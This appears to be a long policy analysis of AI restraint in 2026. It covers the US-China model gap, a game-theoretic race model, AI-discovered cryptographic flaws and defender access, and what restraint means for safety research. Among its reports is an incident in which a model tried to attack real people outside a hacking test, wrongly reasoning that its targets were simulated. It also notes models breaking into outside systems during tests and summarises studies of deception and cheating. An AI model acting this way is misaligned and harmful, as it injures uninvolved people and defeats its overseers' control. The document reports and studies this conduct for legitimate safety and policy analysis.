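The tests that DeepSeek chose to report implied a lag of only two months. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw the results, and kept some of them private, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of advanced science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. In its technical paper, DeepSeek itself put V4 three to six months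 behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Some reports give the gap as a small difference in test scores, which can't be compared directly with a number of months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gives about 3%. When both countries' models are near the top of a test, a long lead in time can appear as a difference of only a few points.

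Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into its own index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

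The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, six to seven months behind. In July, British and American government testers at UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tasks that tested exploiting browser flaws, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so in about half. The testers used only a few benchmarks, so these results are rougher than CAISI's general estimate.

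| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best Chinese open-weight model and best public American models | 3 months (2 at release) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| DeepSeek, on its own V4 | DeepSeek V4 and the best models | 3 to 6 months |
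| Barry, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the best American models | 8 months |

Some of this spread comes from differences in method. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. The gap comes out too long when measured from one of them and too short when measured from the other. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth trend lines and compare those. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks to compare gaps across several years, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period.

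This makes it hard to tell whether China is catching up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had upset the comfortable belief that America was six to 12 months ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations had suggested that the gap might be widening, because American companies use AI to build better AI. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

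None of these estimates includes unreleased models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones, the true lead is longer than estimated.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The American lead over China is largest in chips, and Anthropic wants to build on it. Its May policy paper, *2028* (2026), cites an analysis of the product plans of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and the American company Nvidia. The analysis projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper also cites another study's estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls.

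These figures measure different things. The 4% figure compares only two companies' output, so it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers obtain. The elevenfold advantage depends on rules that were not in force when Anthropic wrote, so the actual advantage was presumably smaller.

Anthropic says American models lead Chinese ones by "at least several months", which is far less than the lead in chips would suggest. It credits Chinese developers with world-class talent, but says they stay close through two workarounds. One is access to banned chips. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models on American chips in South-East Asia, where the export rules don't apply. The other is distillation, in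 which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese companies do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

In Anthropic's first scenario, the US government closes off both routes, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second, it doesn't, and Chinese models are only a few months behind when AI becomes powerful enough to transform economies and armies. Anthropic argues, much as Amodei did in 2025, that a close race would also be bad for safety, because companies would release models without careful testing and governments would hesitate to regulate.

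A lead of 12 to 24 months would be much longer than the present one. The longest gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023 is 14 months, and Ahmed, who also expects export controls and a crackdown on distillation to hurt Chinese developers, expects a lead of nine months at most. In the seven months after Anthropic's paper, the public estimates did not move towards a year. This doesn't refute the forecast, which applies only if policies become stricter, but a lead that doesn't exist yet is a poor basis for planning a long pause.

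### Why a close race can make everyone less safe

Anthropic's point about safety has a mathematical counterpart. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is also the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

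A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins safely if e = 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That would probably end in disaster, but the follower would still prefer a slim chance of winning safely to a win by the leader, which it values at zero. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%.

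Now let enmity fall to 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, because the follower values that outcome at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The follower could win only by going below 0.3 itself, which would be worth less to it, so it has no reason to try. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, when the teams know where they stand:

leader's safety = lead ÷ follower's enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

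In this model, adding rivals increases the danger because it makes it more likely that someone is close behind the leader. Information can also increase the danger. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same moderate safety level. The table shows the chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | No team knows any capabilities | All teams know all capabilities |
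|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% |

Teams that learn they are nearly tied cut safety drastically, and the extra caution of teams with a big lead doesn't make up for it.

The model supports Anthropic's view that a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But it also shows how chip controls could fail. If they doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4, and the resentment they caused doubled China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so we can't use the model to tell which effect would be bigger.

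The argument also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. Anthropic itself doubts this and expects an ongoing contest, and it dislikes the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line. If Anthropic is right, the fourth step of the argument looks weak, because a country that fell behind for a few months could recover. The United States would be well placed to do so, since it would still have its chips after a pause in training.

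A brief loss of the lead could still become permanent in two ways. AI may speed up AI research so much that whoever is ahead keeps pulling further away, or the new leader may do something decisive with its advantage while it lasts. Anthropic gives the example of its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. A lead of a few months could matter for this kind of attack, though how bad a rival's victory would be is a separate question.

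### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

The race model leaves out that followers copy the leader, which makes their capability depend on the leader's. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the present gap matters less than what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide the abilities of Chinese models into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models for research.

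To the extent that Chinese progress is of the second kind, an American slowdown would slow China as well. A developer that relied entirely on distillation could catch up with the best model available to it but never overtake it, so r in the formula above would be close to 0 once it had caught up. If a developer relied entirely on its own work, r would be 1, because it would carry on as before. Nobody has published a good estimate of where Chinese companies lie between the two.

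There are hints that copying matters. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model was so much weaker at hacking. But copying is only one factor, and it goes both ways. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models.

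The effect on the American lead depends on the type of restraint. Distillation requires access to a model, so delaying a release while training continues keeps the new model from copiers and lengthens the lead. During a pause in training, Chinese developers could go on learning for some time from the models already released. Theft of an unreleased model's weights would erase much of the lead at once, with or without restraint.

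The crackdown on distillation that Anthropic wants would probably lengthen the American lead, which would give American companies more time to spare in a later slowdown. But it would also push Chinese companies to rely on their own work, so they would slow down less when American companies did. Chip controls have less of this drawback, because a shortage of chips limits how fast Chinese developers can go even when they have nobody to copy. Anthropic acknowledges the worry that the controls will lead China to build its own advanced chips, but sees little evidence that China is succeeding.

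### What China has said and done

China's stated policy, under its AI+ programme, is to spread AI through the economy and the state as quickly as possible while also regulating it. The programme doesn't commit Chinese companies to slowing down. But Chinese officials don't dismiss the dangers, and in September ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) described both countries as expressing concern about AI's risks.

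On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers putting restricted models on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

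The new licensing restricts what leaves China but doesn't limit what Chinese companies build. It could help them keep a lead if they gained one, much as American controls are meant to protect an American lead. It may also make the gap harder to measure. Anthropic says Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed, and if the licensing encourages that, estimates that rely on open-weight models will miss the best Chinese work.

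### Diplomacy from September to December 2026

In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for a slowdown. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Amodei, Altman and Musk. President Trump answered two days later that whoever wins with AI wins. He didn't want to give up the advantage over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Trump's allies thought the companies' fears were overblown or self-serving, and that legislation or global cooperation looked unlikely before a major incident.

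The Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington later that month. Before the visit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observed that each country saw the other as the problem. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the American side had announced two outcomes of the summit, regular talks on AI between the two governments and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

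Trump then played down going any further. On 26 September he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and added, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported. He preferred a voluntary accord at home, which the leaders of six large American technology companies signed, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

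The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

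Within three months, the governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other about incidents and, by one side's account, to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither had agreed to build anything more slowly. A promise about military decisions does little to slow development, and the other side would find it hard to check.

This record can't show whether China would match American restraint, though it is often cited as evidence that China never would. The United States never offered any restraint, because Trump refused before China had to answer. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, thought Trump's wish to leave AI alone contrasted even with Xi's position. But Xi may have found it easy to sound cautious when he knew nobody would ask him to slow down, so his words aren't good evidence of what he would do either, and the second step of the argument remains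 untested.

Trump's reasoning also undermines the third step. If the United States leads "by a lot", it can delay without falling behind, as Amodei had pointed out. Trump could reasonably reply that a long lead is valuable in itself and that giving up even part of it is a loss. But that loss is smaller than the loss from falling behind.

### How much delay could the lead absorb?

The formula gives a rough answer. The table shows how many months would pass before China drew level.

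| Lead at the start | US stops, China carries on | US at half speed, China carries on | US at half speed, China at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** (Raschka) | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| **8 months** (CAISI) | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| **12 months** (low end of Anthropic's hoped-for lead) | 12 | 24 | 48 |

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute argued that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up. On Raschka's measure, such a pause by the United States would now put China three months ahead if China continued at normal speed. On CAISI's measure, the United States would still be two months ahead. Even on the less favourable estimate, the United States could slow to half speed for six months before China caught up, which makes a slowdown much easier to defend than a pause if the United States has to act alone.

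Even an estimate of three months may overstate the lead. By Mozilla's estimate, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would cover a 4.4-month gap in only about three months. But if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, a lead estimated at three months could last six months or more.

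On present evidence, the United States could probably stop for two or three months on its own without losing the lead, and might manage eight. The two facts that would narrow this range most are what each side has built but not released, and how much Chinese progress would slow if there were nothing new to copy. American officials could learn much about unreleased systems by asking their own companies, but they could find out how much Chinese progress depends on copying only by slowing down and watching what Chinese developers released next.

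## Does restraint weaken defences against attack?

Anthropic has been in the same position as the company with the flaw-finding model. In April 2026 it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried. Anthropic gave access first to organisations that maintain or protect widely used software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and didn't put the model on general sale.

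Critics of restraint fear that withholding AI models capable of finding security flaws leaves defenders worse off, because people look for flaws in much the same way whether they want to fix them or exploit them.

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair and get people to install it. But a single repair then blocks every attack that relies on that flaw.

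The value of repairing a software flaw depends on whether an attacker would have found it. In 2017 the RAND Corporation studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated that other people found and disclosed only about 6% of such flaws within a year. At that rate, most repairs would prevent no attacks for a long time. Two people are probably more likely to find the same flaw if they use AI models that search code in similar ways, which makes early repair more valuable.

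### HAWK, a flaw found before anyone relied on it

Cryptography is a good test of the argument because researchers can often calculate how much easier an attack has become. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message or a software update. Large enough quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break most signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for more schemes that would withstand them. One candidate, HAWK, came from a team that included researchers in Leiden and at the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

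The AI model Mythos Preview found a better way to attack HAWK, a cryptographic scheme that had withstood two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Several copies of the model read the literature, tried ideas and ran experiments. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to exploit it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on project management.

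The attack cut HAWK's effective key strength in half. For the smallest version, experts had thought an attacker would need about 2⁶⁴ steps to recover a secret key, and Mythos Preview brought that down to 2³⁸:

2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million

The attack now took 67 million times less computation. Larger versions of HAWK were still impractical to attack, but the scheme would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would have removed much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers confirmed the finding (Birch 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*) and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process.

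Nobody was using HAWK, so nobody had to repair anything. If NIST had adopted it first, companies might have had to replace it in millions of devices. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is an ideal time for AI to have become good at breaking codes, because the world is just now choosing replacements for its old ones. He allows for one exception, which is that AI might undermine all the mathematical problems that codes depend on.

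The benefit to defenders is smaller than it first appears, because human reviewers might have caught the weakness in time. They had found serious flaws in several earlier candidates, including SIKE, which a laptop could break in an hour. So Mythos Preview helped by finding the weakness sooner and by removing the chance that everybody would miss it until after adoption.

Another of Mythos Preview's results, an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, was much harder to use. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type. The weakened form repeats the scrambling step seven times instead of ten, so the full cipher is unaffected. The model took a week to produce the result, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it worked. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, also considered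 the two findings very different in quality.

Software defenders have the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic says models now find so many bugs that the people who sort, check and repair them struggle to keep up. A report of a flaw that nobody has time to fix doesn't protect anyone, and a leaked report helps attackers.

### RSA, a flaw that people already knew about

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who can work out the two primes can impersonate the key's owner or read messages meant for them. Longer keys are harder to break, and their length is measured in bits.

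In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found one way to reduce the cost of forging signatures for 1024-bit RSA keys and another to reduce the cost of factoring the keys (Kovacs 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Two months earlier, an Anthropic researcher had used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number. That was the second factoring record in 16 days, but 2048-bit keys are still out of reach for ordinary computers (Ivezic 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

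HAWK's designers learned something new, but the owners of 1024-bit keys had been warned long before. NIST had told American government agencies to stop signing with such keys after 2013, and longer keys were available as a replacement. A better model can't do much for defenders who have put off a known fix for more than a decade. The new findings may frighten some of them into upgrading, but until they do, an easier attack mostly helps attackers.

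### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

The weaknesses that alarmed the American government in late 2026 were in cryptography that people use and had thought secure. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some systems in use.

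The next day, *The New York Times* reported that the agency had gone further. Some weeks earlier, the NSA had asked both companies to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA, according to the summary of the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In the statement, which did not mention a pause, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, were not publishing their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to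 develop new attacks. They also brought forward the replacement of their own vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

A day later, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had indeed asked companies to pause this work, but that it was unclear whether all of them had. He wrote that the companies had not broken the internet's encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research. On 8 December the NSA pushed back against the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It remains disputed whether there was a pause and how far it went.

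Even the reported request would not have stopped all research. A small group would still have looked for weaknesses on the defenders' behalf, and fewer people could have leaked them. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, which gave it another reason to keep new attacks secret. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive mattered more.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports withholding dangerous details of a discovery while people prepare a repair, but she doesn't support holding back the discovery itself. People trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption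 products, so she has a commercial interest, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

Her argument is strong where rivals can make the same discovery themselves, but weaker where they would have to steal it. If Chinese researchers were two years from finding an attack but could steal it from an American company next month, American research would make the danger arrive sooner. Her two recommendations are also in some tension, because the open scrutiny she values is impossible while the companies keep their methods secret.

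Delay also matters because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. New codes protect only messages sent after the switch, so each month of delay adds to what an adversary may eventually read. Pausing the research would not have removed the weaknesses, and it might have delayed the warning that made companies hurry. But the NSA and the companies already had enough evidence to give that warning, and further attacks would add less evidence than the first ones did.

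### What decides who gains

The three cases turned out differently mainly because of how long repairs take. A simple formula shows how this interacts with access:

exposed time = time defenders need for repairs − their head start (never less than zero)

Suppose attackers will have an equally good model in six months, which is roughly how far Barry estimated that open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. The repair times are invented.

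| Policy | Defenders get the model | Attackers get an equal one | Exposed time if repairs take 4 months | Exposed time if repairs take 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release to everyone now** | Now | Now | 4 months | 36 months |
| **Withhold from everyone** | Month 6 | Month 6 | 4 months | 36 months |
| **Defenders first** | Now | Month 6 | None | 30 months |

Withholding the model from everyone postpones the exposure without shortening it. That can still be worthwhile if defenders use the six months well, for instance by listing which machines depend on old cryptography, as the NSA advises. Giving defenders the model first eliminates the exposure only if repairs are fast.

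Some repairs are very slow. The NSA warns that cryptography built into some hardware may be difficult or impossible to update, so owners may have to buy new equipment. Biological defences may take even longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years going through regulators, and plausibly suggests that faster approval could help defend against biological attacks. While approval remains this slow, a model that gave attackers and defenders equal knowledge of diseases would probably favour the attackers.

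The cost of an attack also matters. A large criminal group could afford the $100,000 that Anthropic spent finding an attack on HAWK, but running an attack can cost more than finding it. HAWK's larger keys remained impractical to break after the discovery. For 1024-bit RSA, lower costs may let more groups afford an attack.

How long the head start lasts depends on rivals' pace and on secrecy. In June 2026, a group of intelligence agencies warned that the timeline for AI-powered attacks "is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The agencies recommended using AI to strengthen defences. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that organisations such as hospitals and water plants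 had a "limited window" to prepare. Some of the signatories sell the AI that those organisations would use, but they also have much to lose from attacks.

### Who counts as a defender?

Developers have begun to treat early access for defenders as normal. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. It planned to release the model widely but limit the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

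The difficulty is deciding whom to trust. A short list is safer, but it tends to favour large companies over small hospitals and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software. A long list covers more of the systems that need protection but gives more people the chance to misuse or leak the model. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of letting it fall into the wrong hands, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% for ten organisations and 40% for fifty:

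chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

A company can reduce the risk of misuse by running the model on its own computers, where it can watch for suspicious requests and cut people off. This doesn't prevent every misuse, because an attacker's search for flaws looks much like a defender's. The model itself may also act badly even when its users are trustworthy. Some models have broken into outside systems during tests.

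Defenders sometimes don't need access to the model. HAWK's designers only needed to know about the weakness, and Anthropic told them more than a month before it told the public. Private reports like this are a risk-superior move, but they have limits. Anthropic can't inspect a bank's private software without the bank's permission, and its researchers admit that in cryptography they are reaching the limits of their knowledge. Wider access becomes more useful as the number of systems to check grows.

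### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general version of this approach, which he called differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against other technologies. Bostrom thinks the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if all of them arrive eventually. A world that adopts post-quantum cryptography before code-breaking models spread is much safer than one that adopts it afterwards.

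The approach is easiest to apply when the technologies are separate. A government can pay for vaccines without paying for research that makes viruses more dangerous. Mythos Preview is harder to classify, because its attack on HAWK also kept a weak scheme out of use. People can influence the order of events with such a model mainly by choosing who gets it first and what they do with it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea, "d/acc", in a 2023 essay responding to Andreessen's manifesto. The d stands for defensive, but also for decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin wants faster progress in technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software, better ventilation against airborne disease and tools that help people judge what is true. He prefers these technologies partly because they protect people without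 requiring anyone to decide who is good or bad.

That makes his argument an awkward fit for programmes like Glasswing, in which one company chooses the defenders. Bostrom's version fits them better because it doesn't require the defensive technology to be open to everyone.

Defensive acceleration is also compatible with some restraint. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin suggested that, in case legal liability for harm from AI wasn't enough, people should prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time, so that they could get ready. He thought defenders might one day need AI to slow down, whereas Andreessen treated any slowing as harmful.

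### Which restraints does this count against?

The evidence is strongest against restraint that stops defenders from looking for flaws. A ban on testing whether models can break codes would have left HAWK in NIST's competition and could have delayed the December warning. A rule that kept strong models from everyone, including the people who maintain important software, would waste careful developers' head start.

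The need for defence is a weak argument against delaying public release. Mythos Preview wasn't available to the public when it found the weakness in HAWK, and the companies found the later weaknesses in unreleased models too. Amodei, whose company would be subject to the rule, wants powerful models to be tested independently and the government to be able to block or reverse their release if they pose unacceptable risks in areas such as cybersecurity. Such a rule could still weaken defences if "release" included giving a model to a hospital's security staff, so legislators would need to exempt defenders.

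A pause in training is a harder case. It would delay the better models that might find the next HAWK, and if rivals carried on, it would shorten the defenders' head start. But defenders already have more reported bugs than they can repair. As long as people limit the pace of repairs, a model that finds more bugs adds less protection than its abilities suggest, and a pause would give defenders time to work through the backlog. This would change if AI could write, check and install most repairs without much human help, because a better model would then speed up the whole process.

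Restraint may be the better defence for equipment that nobody can update. Finding its flaws sooner doesn't help much if replacing it takes three years. Its owners benefit from anything that delays attackers for that long, including a verified international pause, if they use the time to replace it.

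## Does restraint deprive safety research of the models it needs?

Safety researchers also need strong models, to find out how AI goes wrong and how to prevent it. Much of their work concerns misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Critics of restraint make three separate claims about this research:

- Researchers can study dangerous behaviour only in models that are capable of it.
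- Capable models can do safety research themselves, so holding them back slows the research down.
- A pause lets chips and methods accumulate, so progress afterwards will be too sudden for researchers to follow.

### What can weaker models teach?

OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is weak evidence that safety research needs such models, because a company that spends its time on its newest models will make most of its discoveries there.

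Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes a better case, though he uses it to argue for slowing down now. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of serious deception, cheating or hacking. Studying their misalignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could let researchers greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

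An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026 supports him. During a hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Nobody could have learned this from a 2023 model, which couldn't have carried out the attack.

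Still, the comparison with bacteria goes too far. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied deception, cheating and eight other failures in open models with only two to seven billion parameters, tiny by current standards. One failure was sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and 98% of the methods proposed against it built on a technique published in 2023. Some research from that year was evidently worth doing, even though nobody could yet study agents that attack strangers.

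Amodei's argument is also about when to pause. During a pause, researchers would keep existing models and lose only what they would have learned from stronger ones. That loss would have been large in 2023, but a pause now would leave them with models that can already deceive, cheat and hack.

Safety researchers who study only present models would miss some failures. Chen and colleagues warn that certain ones first appear in the strongest models, and that others were too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built a test for them. Nobody can list these failures in advance, so work on present models cannot prove that the next model will be safe.

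### A year or two, or many years?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks Amodei underestimates how much time researchers need. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He and his colleagues don't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align an AI far more capable than people. Their view takes into account the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, but they call those plans nebulous.

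These two positions are partly compatible. If an extra year cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% (invented numbers), Amodei would be right that the year had greatly reduced the risk, and Lifland could still refuse to go ahead at 5%. They disagree more sharply over Amodei's second essay, from the end of November, which Lifland reads as implying that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risk very small.

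Even the shorter period is longer than the present American lead over China, so Chinese developers would probably have to slow down too.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

If AI can do safety research, people may need less time for it, and withholding the best models may waste some of that time. Chen and colleagues tested whether AI can do this research, using agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on each of the ten failures for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to train the small model and wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results. A second AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the small model, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests.

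The score for each test was:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each test with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

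The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best method for each also beat the untrained model on a test the agents didn't know about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, the researchers asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety for ideas, giving each person up to eight hours to develop one. The 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of them, no human idea improved the score while leaving the model's general abilities intact.

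The comparison was very uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people supplied about four ideas per failure and couldn't see a result and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. When scores are noisy, the best of 150 will be high partly through luck. The study is better evidence that agents can search through many possible fixes cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and the researchers paid each person $150.

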